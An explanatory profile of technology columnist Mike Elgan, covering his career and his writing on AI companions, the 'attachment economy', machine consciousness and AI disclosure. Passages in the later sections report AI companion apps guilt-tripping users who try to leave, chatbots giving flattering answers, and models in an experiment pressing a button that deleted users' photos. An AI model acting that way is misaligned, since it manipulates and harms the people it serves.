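# Mike Elgan: career as a technology columnist and writing on artificial intelligence

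## Career as an editor, columnist and podcast host

Mike Elgan is an American technology journalist, opinion columnist and podcaster. He edited Windows Magazine in the second half of the 1990s, later wrote columns for several technology publications, and anchored the daily podcast *Tech News Today* in 2014 and 2015. His main subject today is artificial intelligence. *About*, a short biography on the website of Elgan Media, the publishing company he co-owns, lists AI first among his specialties, which also include AI glasses, virtual reality, synthetic media and the future of work. Elgan Media lists the newsletter Machine Society and the podcast Superintelligent among its own and associated brands.

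Elgan's writing on AI largely concerns generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in large amounts of material. A chatbot is a program that converses with users. Today it is usually built on a large language model, which learns from huge quantities of text to predict what words come next. An AI agent uses a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, such as sending email or running programs. None of this was on sale when Elgan began writing about personal computers, although one of his early columns is about a talking assistant for Windows 95.

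### Windows Magazine

Windows Magazine was a monthly for people who used Microsoft's operating system at work or at home. James Fawcette founded it in 1990, and the publisher CMP Media bought it the next year. By 1999 it had a circulation of about 800,000.

Elgan's biographies differ on when he was an editor. According to *Mike Elgan*, a profile on the site of TWiT, the podcast network that later employed him, he was chief editor of several technology publications, including Windows Magazine, "between the late 1990s and 2003". In a first-person biography for IBM, also titled *Mike Elgan*, he dates the start of these jobs to the early 1990s.

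Elgan's byline in Windows Magazine still called him "Executive Editor" in February 1996. It changed to "Editor" in March, and he still had that title in October 1997. By June 1999 the editor-in-chief was Russell Glitman, according to CMP Media's *CMP Converts Windows Magazine to an Online-Only Information Source* (1999). Elgan therefore became editor in early 1996, later than one biography says and slightly earlier than the other says, and left the post between late 1997 and mid-1999. The other publications remain unidentified. Both biographies credit him with founding, co-founding or launching most of them, but neither names any except Windows Magazine.

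In 1996, Elgan ranked below Fred Langa, the editorial director of CMP's personal computing group. Langa wrote the opening column, "Start", and Elgan wrote the next one, "The Explorer". By July 1997, Elgan had taken over "Start".

Elgan's work as an editor is clearest in *We're Building a Better WINDOWS Magazine* (1996), a column explaining a redesign to readers. The magazine had always reviewed products in two ways, in first looks at single new products and in large roundups that compared many similar ones. Product cycles had become so short that some products in a roundup were months old when it appeared. The editors therefore merged the two into one section for new products only, and added a list of recommended hardware and software that they would update every month. They also introduced a five-point score and a short list of pros and cons for each product, and planned a supplement for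 network administrators every second month. Elgan credited six colleagues by name with the new reviews section. Much of the rest of the column is about the internet. The magazine already had a website and areas on America Online and CompuServe, where Elgan promised news and columns that would not appear in print.

### Forecasts and arguments of the 1990s

Elgan presented his February 1996 column as an exclusive on Microsoft Phone, the talking assistant. The program turned a Windows 95 computer into a telephone, an answering machine and what he called a personal assistant. Users could tell the computer to call a relative or open a particular spreadsheet. They could also assign a spoken phrase to a series of recent keystrokes, which the program would replay whenever it heard the phrase. Travelers could phone their own PC and have it read out their email. By default, the program listened only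 while the mouse pointer was in a corner of the screen. Elgan approved of this, imagining that a computer might otherwise hear someone joke about reformatting the hard disk and do it.

The program had no language model and ran commands that the user had to set up or know, so it was not an AI agent in the present sense. Still, the worry that a machine might act on words nobody meant as an instruction is familiar. Elgan also listed the program's drawbacks: probable bugs, a robotic accent, heavy use of disk space and an unknown price. He predicted that Microsoft would build it into Windows within two years, probably at no charge, and that this would make voice control ordinary. He based the forecast on interviews with senior Microsoft executives, who had an interest in encouraging it. When he previewed the next version of Windows in *Win98* (1997), he counted 20 new small applications and 22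 new internet features but did not mention Microsoft Phone.

Elgan sometimes reviews his own predictions. In *I'm Not a Fortune Teller (But I Play One on TV)* (1996), he returned to three he had made in February 1995. Two of them were that public excitement over the text-only parts of the internet, such as telnet and gopher, was a fad, and that the World Wide Web would grow very fast. He counted both as correct, with good reason, and recalled that radio and television shows had phoned him in disbelief about the first.

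The third prediction was that most people would reach the web through online services, the subscription networks such as CompuServe and Prodigy. It was in trouble, as Elgan himself noted, because Apple had closed its service and the owners of CompuServe and Prodigy wanted to sell. He amended the forecast to say that people would go through an online service or their employer's internal network, because the open web was slow and insecure. Adding office networks made the prediction much easier to fulfill, so his assessment of it was more lenient than it looks. Fourteen months later, in *Stop Browsing the Web* (1997), he had shifted his attention from online services to search tools, telling readers that "browsing is dead" and that, with more than 120 million pages online, only focused searching would find what they wanted.

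His longest argument of the period, spread over three issues, was about government and Microsoft. In December 1996 he argued for splitting the company in two, and the next month, in *Justice Department: Hands Off Microsoft!* (1997), he argued against it. He wrote that Microsoft's critics would lose in court because they would have to prove that prices were rising and innovation was slowing, and neither was true. The company had spent 1996 scrambling to catch up with the internet, which did not look to him like the behavior of a firm in control of its market. He also argued that Microsoft's size helped users, since only a dominant company could force hardware makers to adopt Plug and Play, the system by which Windows sets up new devices automatically. A split would also oblige officials to keep deciding whether products such as web browsers and text editors were part of an operating system,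 and Elgan did not want lawyers making those decisions.

He had promised to give a month to readers' views and a few of his own. The February contents page of Windows Magazine (1997) sums up his conclusion in one line, that the marketplace, not the government, should keep Microsoft in check. In 2000 a federal judge ordered Microsoft to split in two. An appeals court threw out that order the following year but upheld the finding that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. Elgan was wrong that the critics would lose, but the breakup he opposed never happened. The browser question, which he had treated as a reason for courts to stay away, became central to the case.

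CMP stopped printing the magazine with the August 1999 issue and kept the website going until 2001. Elgan stayed on as a contributor. CMP announced in September 1999 that he would keep writing for the site and editing its weekly email newsletter, WIN Letter, according to Writers Write's *CMP Names Paul Schindler Editor of WinMag.com* (1999).

### Opinion columns

After his editing jobs ended, in 2003 by TWiT's account, Elgan made his living mainly from opinion columns. *Mike Elgan*, his author page at the corporate computing publication Datamation, lists Datamation, Computerworld, Forbes, eWeek, Baseline, Cult of Mac and Cult of Android. His IBM biography adds news analysis for Fast Company. He is best known for his Computerworld column, but its starting date is uncertain. In the IBM biography he calls the column weekly and popular but gives no year.

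Elgan's Datamation column seems to have begun around the spring of 2007. This estimate is based on the position of his May 2008 pieces in the site's archive, *Posts by Mike Elgan*, which holds a little over 350 pieces. It assumes that he kept a steady pace of about one a week, the rate at which Datamation ran twelve of his pieces between July 30 and October 15, 2008.

Elgan wrote about more than Windows that year. On May 22 he asked whether there was a cure for the "distraction virus". On June 19 he wrote about a federal appeals court ruling that employers could not read workers' messages without permission if an outside company provided the service. Other columns dealt with social networks, surveillance at the Beijing Olympics and electronics makers' claims to be "green". He still declared technologies dead, as he had done with browsing in 1997. On June 25 he announced that "The Mouse Is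 Dead" and told readers that they might never buy another one. On July 9, the day after Google released a virtual world called Lively, he published a column under the headline "How Google's Virtual World Will Change the Real One". Google closed Lively at the end of that year. Editors often write headlines, which often overstate what follows, but a columnist who writes about products in the week they appear will get a fair number of them wrong.

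By February 2013, Elgan had 2 million followers on Google+, Google's social network at the time. Outside records also confirm some of his press appearances. In October 1996, CNN used him as a source for a report on the year 2000 computer bug, and in December 1997, The New York Times used him for one on Microsoft. The BBC also used him as a source in 2010, as did NPR in January 2014.

Elgan himself is the only source for the larger claims about his career, which include guest spots on CNBC and Fox News, hundreds of panels moderated, consulting for the publisher Ziff Davis, and "thousands" of columns with a combined readership of millions a month. The IBM biography and the two that TWiT published make these claims in nearly identical sentences, so the three count as one source. The figure for columns is possible but high. A decade of weekly pieces for Computerworld would come to about 500,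 and the whole Datamation archive adds some 350, so many more would have to have appeared in other outlets.

### TWiT and Tech News Today

The broadcaster Leo Laporte founded TWiT, a podcast network named after its main show, *This Week in Tech*. Tom Merritt hosted the network's daily news program, *Tech News Today*, and had done so over Skype since moving to Los Angeles in 2012.

In December 2013, Laporte announced in *Changes at TWiT, Part 1* that he would not renew Merritt's contract. He called Merritt a dear friend and said that the network had been "mostly happy" with the remote arrangement, but that it had lost something without Merritt's leadership in the studio. He wanted an anchor who worked on site and a news director who could build up a news organization. A second post, *Changes at TWiT, Part 2*, named Elgan to both jobs, starting on January 2, 2014. Laporte described the hiring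 as part of an expansion that would also bring more breaking news and, from January 13, a new evening program, Tech News 2Night. The rest of Merritt's team, Sarah Lane, Iyaz Akhtar and Jason Howell, stayed with the show.

Merritt wrote in *TWiT and Conversations* that he had heard the news on a Tuesday and agreed to keep it quiet until Thursday. That evening Laporte changed his mind about another of Merritt's programs, Frame Rate, and Merritt politely declined. Merritt only quoted Laporte on the reason for the decision and explained that everyone involved had agreed to say little more, so his post does not independently confirm the motive. He called Elgan's appointment as his successor "a great call" and noted that Elgan would be the network's first official news director.

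Elgan held the two jobs for just under two years and presented his last episode on December 7, 2015. According to TWiT's *Tech News Today in 2016* (2015), he left to concentrate on writing and go back to traveling the world. Megan Morrone took over for the rest of the month, and she and Howell became the regular hosts on January 4, 2016. Elgan returned to the network as a guest on This Week in Tech and This Week in Google while living as what TWiT calls a "digital nomad", someone who works online from wherever they are. He kept writing his weekly Computerworld column and pieces for Fast Company.

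## The Machine Society newsletter and the turn to AI

After leaving TWiT, Elgan started his own outlets while continuing to write columns. The main one is Machine Society, a newsletter on Substack, which lets writers email articles to subscribers and charge for some of them.

### Machine Society

*Machine Society*, an entry in Reletter's newsletter directory, listed the newsletter as six years old in November 2026, which puts its start at about 2020. The entry's address contains "mikes-list", so the newsletter was probably once called Mike's List. It is unclear when or why Elgan changed the name. The newsletter had its present name by February 2025, when Elgan and Emily Forlini linked to a Machine Society article in the episode notes of *Superintelligent*, the podcast they host together.

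Elgan describes the newsletter as "cyberpunk non-fiction". Cyberpunk is science fiction in which advanced technology coexists with social decay, and the phrase implies that such a world has arrived. He then lists the same nine subjects as in his Elgan Media biography. Six of them are AI glasses, virtual reality or related technologies such as "mixed reality" and "spatial computing".

Of the five latest issues that Reletter listed, from September 23 to October 14, 2026, four are about AI or the industry behind it, and none has a headline about glasses or virtual reality. The four cover a Midwestern city's plan to outlaw superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task), the AI company Anthropic's views on machine consciousness, competition with China over AI's social effects, and data centers. In the fifth, Elgan disputed a popular story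 that Ukrainian strikes had knocked out Russian disinformation on social media. He opens issues with a place and date in capitals, as a wire service does, but he writes opinion. For example, the summary under the headline "Data centers are theft" begins, "Data centers are good. I like data centers."

Reletter describes the newsletter as twice weekly, but its count of 394 issues over six years averages only a little more than one a week. The pace has also been uneven. Elgan published four issues in the first two weeks of October 2026, and in late November Reletter still listed nothing newer.

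The newsletter has both free and paid issues. Of those five, only the one on Ukraine was free, and the four on AI were for paying subscribers. Reletter, a third party, roughly categorizes the number of paying subscribers as "tens". There may be far more free subscribers, whom this figure leaves out. If the figure is about right, fewer than a hundred people had full access to the four AI issues. His Computerworld column almost certainly reaches many more people than the newsletter's paid issues do.

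### Dating the turn to AI

The dated examples below show clearly that Elgan's subjects changed, but not in which year. The change may have followed the November 2022 release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI widely known. Testing this would require comparing equal stretches of his Computerworld column from just before and just after the release, and the examples come from other years.

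The older examples are the twelve columns that Datamation lists between May 13 and July 23, 2008. Going by their titles, none is about AI, and most are about phones, PCs, Apple and office life. The newer ones are 13 Computerworld columns that Elgan and Forlini linked in their podcast notes between February and May 2025. Five have AI or an AI company in the title. Another six are about robots, always-listening glasses, instant translation and "fake friends", all of which now depend on AI to some degree. The last two are about drones.

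The newer group of columns probably makes the change look larger than it was, because the hosts chose columns that would make good conversation on a technology show. A great deal besides ChatGPT also happened in the 17 years between the two groups. Elgan has always written about whatever the industry was selling, which was the iPhone and its imitators in 2008 and AI in 2025, so his titles changed partly because the products did.

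Elgan was interested in AI before 2022. In March 2017 the website Voicebot interviewed him for *Mike Elgan Says Voice Assistants Will Deliver Augmented Humanity*. Voicebot introduced him as a commentator on voice computing, virtual assistants and AI who expected them to affect the world even more than mobile phones and the web had.

On the other hand, Elgan was not yet billed as an AI specialist in February 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT appeared. When he spoke that month at a conference on the future of work run by Foundry, the publisher of Computerworld, Foundry described him as a specialist in "technology-enabled growth for careers, cultures and corporations". Speakers reuse such biographies for years, so the wording is weak evidence. The topic of his half-hour talk is better evidence, because he was there to tell executives what they might be neglecting while generative AI had everyone's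 attention. A year later, AI was the main subject of his columns and of a new podcast. The turn therefore looks gradual, with nothing here to single out 2022, and it was complete by early 2025.

He also returned to older interests. He had discussed virtual assistants in his 1996 preview of Microsoft Phone and in the 2017 interview, and he took them up again in a May 2025 column on Perplexity, an AI search company that was turning its product into an assistant. He also returned to the future of work, his topic at the Foundry conference, now focusing on AI and layoffs.

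Smart glasses are the most awkward case. In February 2025 Elgan published a column called "Why I want glasses that are always listening", and he and Forlini discussed the ethics of recording people without permission in an episode titled "The Pro-Lifelog Position" (a lifelog is a continuous record of someone's life). A year later, in "The Creepy Weirdo Industrial Complex", they discussed people on dates who now have to worry that the other person's glasses are recording them. Anyone who wears the glasses is a stranger to most of the people they record, which makes it awkward, though possible, to want a pair and dislike them on strangers.

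### Unicorn Roast and Superintelligent

Forlini was a reporter at PCMag when the podcast began, and by July 2026 the episode notes linked to her work at Fortune. In a trial episode on January 23, 2025, the two hosts explained how they came to start a podcast, tried out names and settled on Unicorn Roast. In business slang, a unicorn is a private startup worth at least $1 billion. The first official episode, "Bozo Billionaires", came out five days later and covered Stargate, a $500 billion AI project that President Trump had just announced, and false news summaries produced by Apple's AI.

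On June 2, 2025, they released "Why we're renaming the podcast", and on July 12 they introduced the show as Superintelligent. They gave no reason for the change in the June episode's published notes. The name is probably a pun, since the hosts promise "smart conversation" in their description of the show and discussed superintelligence as a concept in the July episode. It also suits the podcast's content, because by then they spent more time on chatbots and AI devices than on startups.

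Each host brings recent articles, often their own, and they discuss them for between half an hour and an hour. They released seven episodes in the seven weeks from January 12 to March 2, 2026. Forlini then went on leave, and Elgan recorded some episodes alone, at longer intervals. In the June 2025 episode, both hosts said they were against making money from podcasting. In the spring of 2026, the show had seven ratings on Apple Podcasts, averaging 4.6 out of 5.

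In the notes to each 2026 episode, the hosts disclose that they use chatbots to produce keywords, suggest links and write a first draft of the episode summary, which they say they edit heavily. They reach these chatbots through Kagi, a search company, and disclose that Elgan's son Kevin, who produces the podcast, works there. The notes for January 26, 2026 also link to a Kagi announcement about its AI assistant. In the spring, Kevin Elgan was the guest on an episode about AI in schools. The notes identified him as Kagi's head of education and the creator of a smart speaker that teaches children about AI.

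In a solo episode from May 2026, "Rise of the AI-Pilled Tokenmaxxers", Elgan argued that some heavy users of AI are addicted to it. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage, and a "tokenmaxxer" tries to use as many as possible. Elgan described programmers who spend 16 hours at a stretch directing AI to write code, and employers who encourage this with leaderboards. He suggested ways to cut down, such as a regular day without AI.

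Elgan's evidence is mixed. One report he linked to was about a Disney employee who called Claude, Anthropic's AI model, 51,000 times a day. That is one call every 1.7 seconds around the clock, which no person could do by hand, so the figure reflects automated software running up a bill and is weak evidence of compulsion. The leaderboards support his case better because they reward usage whether or not it produces anything useful.

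Six days later, in "Is AI a breakthrough in consumer advocacy?", Elgan and Forlini discussed how chatbots can help people deal with insurers, mechanics and doctors. Forlini's mother had used ChatGPT to avoid a $5,000 insurance deductible. The hosts also said that chatbots' answers can be false or flattering, and that a contractor on the other side of a dispute can use a chatbot too. The examples are anecdotes, and people are more likely to talk about a chatbot that saved them money than one that wasted their time.

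Elgan added a long "Super Prompt," adapted from one by the investor Marc Andreessen, for listeners to paste before their questions. It instructs the chatbot to put the strongest counterargument first, state how confident it is and never praise the question. Those instructions may well reduce flattery, since they concern the form of the answer. The prompt also tells the chatbot never to make anything up, which is much less likely to work because a model often cannot reliably identify its own false statements.

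### Column, newsletter, podcast and blog

Most of this work comes under Elgan Media, a California company that Elgan founded in about 2005, going by the Voicebot interview. The company also runs a diet brand called the Spartan Diet and Gastronomad, which offers hosted culinary trips and has its own book and newsletter. Its brands now include The Attachment Economy, a separate Substack publication named after Elgan's term for businesses that profit from people's emotional bonds with AI products.

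Elgan often covers one subject in several outlets. In early 2025, Apple showed a robotic lamp that moved as if it had feelings. Elgan wrote a Computerworld column titled "Apple's emotional lamp and the future of robots" and a Machine Society article titled "Apple Is Lying: Robots Don't Feel Emotions". He then discussed both on the podcast with Forlini, a fellow journalist who can question him there about his work. The two titles reflect fairly well how the publications usually differ. In Computerworld, whose readers work in corporate technology, he tends to ask where an industry is going. In the newsletter he is blunter and more political, and he sometimes sets technology companies aside for a week to write about Russia.

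Elgan used to promote his other work on his personal blog. He now uses it for short opinion posts, many of them not about AI. In an August post, *The one fatal flaw in Google's 'Lake America' defense*, Elgan (2026) attacked Google for relabeling Lake Ontario on its maps for American users after a change in the federal database of place names. Google said it was following its usual official source. Elgan replied that the source had been worth following only while independent professionals controlled it. In two other posts that month, he complained that Google News no longer applied his search settings.

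Elgan announced the change on February 18, 2026, in a post called "Blowing up my blog and starting over". He wrote that he had blogged since the 1990s, at first to share odd things he came across as a technology journalist, and in recent years to promote himself. "It hasn't gone well," he wrote. He would stop promoting his work there and use the blog for the observations and advice he had been giving away on social networks. He had already moved his photographs from Instagram to Flickr, where he had almost no followers but the pictures looked better. He said Instagram was hiding his posts because he had criticized its owner, Meta, but gave no evidence.

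Two days later he gave a further reason. He cited the early blogger Dave Winer's definition of a blog as "the unedited voice of a person" and argued that such a voice is worth more now that machines write so much of what is online. His old blog had offered little writing of that kind. Of the seven posts between late December 2025 and the announcement, six directed readers to a column, a newsletter article or a podcast episode. The seventh was a list of the virtues in Marcus Aurelius' *Meditations*, which Elgan had asked Google's chatbot Gemini to compile. Earlier, he had also used the blog to announce his guest appearances on TWiT programs.

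Elgan has kept his promise about promotion, and none of the twelve blog posts he published from February 19 to the end of August advertises his other work. He published nine of them in the first seven weeks, then nothing for nearly four months. He also stayed on social networks. In early June, during that gap, Elgan (2026) was posting links to news stories on the network Nostr several times a day, each with a joke or a striking number and the tag #MachineSociety.

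## Emotional attachment, machine consciousness and human authenticity

### The attachment economy

Elgan's main argument about emotional bonds with machines begins in his Computerworld column of January 30, 2026, *Connecting the dots on the 'attachment economy'*. The column starts from the attention economy, a business model in which companies compete for people's attention and sell it to advertisers. Online content is practically unlimited but people's time is limited, so Meta competes with books, plays and nature walks as well as TikTok and YouTube. It can grow only by getting better at attracting attention, which in Elgan's view is why social networks are full of rage bait, pornography and AI slop (cheap machine-made content published in bulk with little human care). He noted that average time spent on Instagram grew by 24% after Meta added Reels, its short videos.

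*The attachment economy is now coming to your desk*, an undated Computerworld column that is almost certainly also Elgan's, traces the idea of the attention economy to the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1971 that a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention. It argues that grabbing attention is no longer enough to win, so companies use AI to give chatbots and robots personalities that people will grow fond of. It calls the business of making money from that fondness the attachment economy. The column accuses eight apps that offer AI companions, meaning chatbots or robots designed to act as a friend, partner or pet, of faking human characteristics to sell subscriptions. Replika and Character.AI are the best known of the eight. The column then turns to robots such as Casio's Moflin, a small furry pet, and Mission AI's Unee.

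The argument is weakest in claiming that competition for attention has reached a ceiling. By the January column's figures, the average user spends 18 hours and 44 minutes a month on Meta's services and 34 hours and 15 minutes on TikTok. Meta could therefore still gain a lot of users' time by copying TikTok, and Reels suggests that copying works. Companies may have turned to attachment simply because language models made a convincing personality cheap to produce.

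An advertising business earns more the longer people use its product, but a companion app with a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra from long conversations and has to pay for the computing. It mainly needs customers not to cancel, and few things discourage canceling as much as the feeling of abandoning a friend. The theory therefore fits subscription apps well, but it fits robots less well because a company that sells a device usually earns most of its money before the buyer has become attached to it.

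Elgan has a Substack publication named after the term "attachment economy", but it is not clear who used the term first. Zak Stein, a researcher who founded the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, uses it in *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*, an undated summary of an interview with him from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for less manipulative technology. The phrase is an obvious variation on "attention economy", so two people could easily have come up with it separately.

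Stein is more interested in what happens to users than in how companies make money. He describes attachment as the system through which infants bond with caregivers and which shapes their later relationships. He worries less about the widely reported cases of "AI psychosis", in which chatbot users develop delusions, than about a milder and much more common change, in which people come to prefer confiding in machines rather than in friends or parents. He also hypothesizes that spending hours reading the emotions of something that has none may damage a person's grip on reality, but he offers no measurements.

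A therapist commenting on the Center's article called AI companions a "symptom and accelerant" of loneliness and said that the loneliness was there first. This is a problem for Elgan as well as Stein, because if lonely people seek out AI companions, finding many lonely users is little evidence that the companions made them lonely.

Experiments can partly separate the two explanations. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Those who used the chatbot most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so the therapist's explanation remains possible.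 The voices at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but this advantage faded with heavy use. That fits poorly with the idea that a more humanlike product always creates stronger dependence, although ChatGPT is a general assistant and not a companion app.

There is also good evidence of benefit. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reports that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube. In a separate study, the chatbot kept reducing loneliness over a week. Feeling heard was a large part of the reason. But a week is short, and a chatbot can comfort people every evening while making it easier for them to stay home.

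*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a study also led by De Freitas, supports Elgan best. The researchers examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps and found that the apps responded manipulatively to more than a third of them, such as by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. One of the six, a wellness app, never did this, so companies can evidently choose not to. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more inclined to abandon the app. Elgan is therefore right that some companies exploit attachment, though it is less certain whether doing so is profitable in the long run.

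### The age of capture and AI slop

In "We live in the age of capture", a blog post from April 3, 2026, Elgan recalled a private mailing list he had belonged to about 12 years earlier, on which four former colleagues swapped jokes and limericks. One of them suddenly became argumentative and began stating falsehoods as facts, and the others eventually removed him. Elgan wrote that he had since watched many people "flip" similarly, becoming devoted Trump supporters, conspiracy theorists or born-again Christians who talked about nothing else. He had lately seen people flip because of chatbots and AI slop, and he expected their number to keep growing.

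Elgan's evidence is all anecdotal. He gives no names, numbers or published cases, and introduces the main claims with phrases such as "I have the idea that". His only detailed example dates from about 2014, years before ChatGPT was released, so it shows at most that people can change abruptly without AI. The category is also too broad, because it covers religious conversion and political enthusiasm as well as delusion. Some of those people may simply have changed their minds in a way Elgan dislikes.

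In December 2025, Elgan wrote in Machine Society about AI slop that "bypasses reason" to work on people's feelings. His example was Chinese parents who use AI to shame their adult children into marrying. He called them "ahead of the curve", a forecast that others will do the same, but worried parents in one country are thin evidence for it. The example is still useful because the person exploiting the emotion is a relative rather than a company, a case that the concept of the attachment economy does not cover.

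### Anthropic and machine consciousness

In *Is AI conscious?*, the October 10 issue of Machine Society, Elgan (2026) mocked Anthropic for treating machine consciousness as an open question. He imagined the company's leaders in robes, chanting in front of a server rack. He was responding to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which mostly clarified rules on matters such as influence operations, weapons and surveillance. Elgan approved of those clarifications but objected to a new ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward the company's models.

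Elgan's main charge is that Anthropic's leaders believe more than they admit. They say publicly only that they do not know whether Claude is conscious. But they have let it end abusive conversations, an ability Elgan calls an "I quit this job" button, and have now banned cruelty to it. He also drew on New York Times reporting on Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder. Olah had disagreed with a papal encyclical's rejection of AI consciousness, and according to two participants, he and his team privately lobbied the pope's advisers to take the idea seriously. Rabbi Mois Navon, who attended a dinner with Anthropic representatives in April 2026, said they related to Claude as "a conscious being". Another guest said Olah feared he had created something that suffered constantly. These accounts are other people's recollections of private conversations, and Olah told the Times that he was "genuinely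 uncertain".

Elgan then asked why intelligent people might believe in AI personhood. Until recently, he wrote, only humans and parrots could talk, so people instinctively take a talking machine for a person, whereas almost nobody attributes feelings to the AI that steers cars or predicts sales. He also blamed AI psychosis and the habit of describing software with words such as "thinks" and "believes". In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott had called such labels "wishful mnemonics", because programmers name a component after what they hope it will do. Elgan also argued that believers wrongly think of humans as computers. Human cognition involves hormones, senses and a body, while a trained language model consists of fixed numbers and has no stake in its own survival.

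Anthropic's stated position is narrower than Elgan's account of it. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the cruelty rule covers only "extreme cases" of repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose, and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Elgan also quoted this limitation. In the constitution it uses to train Claude, Anthropic says it is not sure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally, but considers the question "live enough to warrant caution". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has described the measures in similar terms, and Futurism's *Laud the Claude* quotes him as hesitating even to use the word "conscious".

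This weakens Elgan's inference from actions to beliefs. A company that thought consciousness unlikely could still take easy precautions, and a ban on pointless cruelty barely affects ordinary users. His explanations of why people believe in AI personhood are good reasons to distrust an impression formed by chatting with Claude, but they do not show that the belief is false.

The best reply comes from philosophers who do not claim that today's AI is conscious. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites coverage of two of them in The Guardian. Henry Shevlin warned that being certain AI is not conscious is dogmatic and does not reflect a scientific consensus. Jeff Sebo thought current systems were unlikely to be conscious but expected the idea to become more plausible over time. Elgan's point about bodies and hormones assumes the disputed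 claim that consciousness requires biology.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel, famous for a 1974 essay on what it is like to be a bat, shares that view. In November 2026 he called people concerned with AI welfare "completely idiotic". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, his reason is that reproducing what a brain does is different from reproducing what it experiences. The same summary cites a 2020 survey of 1,092 philosophers, 39% of whom said some future AI systems will be conscious. That minority is much too large to dismiss as a cult, but the survey was about future systems, so it lends little support to the view that Claude suffers now.

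Claude's own statements are poor evidence of whether it is conscious. Jack Lindsey, who studies models' inner workings at Anthropic, told Scientific American that when Claude describes its conscious experience it is "more likely than not" making things up. Researchers have therefore begun to study models' internal activity. *Is AI Conscious, and Can It Feel Pain?* (Batat, 2026) describes a September experiment that found a pattern of activity associated with text about pain. The researchers offered models a "relief" button that also caused harm, such as deleting a user's family photos. The models pressed it at most 4% of the time without intervention, and up to 70.8% of the time when the researchers artificially added the pattern. Batat, who is as skeptical as Elgan, considers this a trained performance. The result shows that the pattern affects what a model does as well as what it says,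 but it cannot show that models feel pain.

Another critic, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, is as sure as Elgan that AI feels nothing, but he adds a practical objection. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) argued that a model trained to think it may have rights will be much harder to control. This objection is stronger than ridicule because it would hold even if Anthropic's uncertainty were sincere and reasonable. However, Suleyman's company competes with Anthropic, and his argument does not settle what to do if models turn out to be conscious.

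Elgan's theory of attachment suggests a more cynical explanation, that people find it harder to abandon a chatbot that might have feelings. But before Anthropic went public in November, it told investors that its concern for its models might lead it to adopt more restrictions than its competitors. Newsroom America reports that the company listed this as a business risk.

### Proving one's humanity and disclosing AI use

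In a Computerworld column in mid-January 2026, Elgan considered how people can show that they are not machines. He argued that perfection and polish now signal cheap AI, and that the way to seem authentic is to "show up as yourself". That month, he and Forlini discussed a similar prediction by Instagram's chief, Adam Mosseri, on their podcast.

Imperfection is a poor signal of human authorship because anyone can ask a chatbot for a few typos and a digression. Relying on it also penalizes people who write carefully or who need software to help them write in a second language.

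Nine days later, in Computerworld's *Always disclose how you use AI*, Elgan recommended a more dependable method, telling readers how AI was used. He pointed out that medical journals, legal regulators and commercial platforms already require or recommend disclosure, and argued for extending the practice to everyday work such as emails, presentations and websites. Readers increasingly assume that AI wrote such things, so in his view writers who say nothing lose trust. He added a disclosure to his two-sentence blog post announcing the column, stating that he had made its words and image without AI.

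For example, in a note at the end of *OpenClaw* (2026), a column about a popular AI agent, Elgan writes that he checked facts with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, through Kagi's AI assistant, and with the Kagi and Google search engines. He discloses that his son works at Kagi, as he does in the podcast notes. After writing the column, he used the AI tools in Lex, a word processor, to find errors and suggest wording changes.

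This disclosure is good because it names each tool and what Elgan used it for, makes clear that he wrote the column before Lex checked it, and reveals a family interest that readers could not have guessed. Readers still have to take his word for it, and they cannot tell which facts Gemini checked or how many of Lex's suggestions he accepted. Using both tools did not guarantee accuracy either, since the column says "Moltbot", an earlier name for OpenClaw, where Elgan clearly means Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. He also uses Lex to remove the same blemishes that he had recommended three weeks earlier as signs of a human author.

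The word "always" makes his advice hard to follow. Several experts in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosures Are Key to Customer Trust* considered universal disclosure impractical. Rainer Hoffmann of the energy company EnBW compared disclosures to privacy statements, which people seldom read. He was talking about companies' products, but people would probably ignore a note under every email too. Notes like Elgan's make more sense under journalism, where readers have a particular reason to care how the writer checked the facts.

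Disclosure can also reduce trust in the writer. The law firm Michalsons describes the research as mixed, saying that disclosure may make academic papers less credible but that organizations can gain trust by doing it well. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann found across 13 experiments that people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. So whether Elgan's rule serves the writer's own interest depends on the chance of getting caught. His better argument is that readers are entitled to know, even when the writer would gain by keeping quiet.

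### Whether AI can write well

On March 17, 2026, Elgan argued on his blog that AI cannot write well and never will. In his view, good writing expresses an individual and communicates that person's experience. It also works as a conversation between people who have both felt pain and love and know what chamomile smells like. A machine has had no experiences and is nobody in particular, he argues, so it can only imitate. But a machine that imitates Hemingway fails to imitate Fitzgerald and Twain, and the greater the writing, the more individual it is. Elgan concludes that AI has mastered only generic prose, which people recognize as "off" because they are human. He considers this great news for anyone willing to learn to write.

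The first premise nearly settles the matter by definition. If good writing has to come from lived experience, a machine cannot produce any, however much readers admire the result. But researchers can test the claim that people can tell the difference, by hiding who wrote what.

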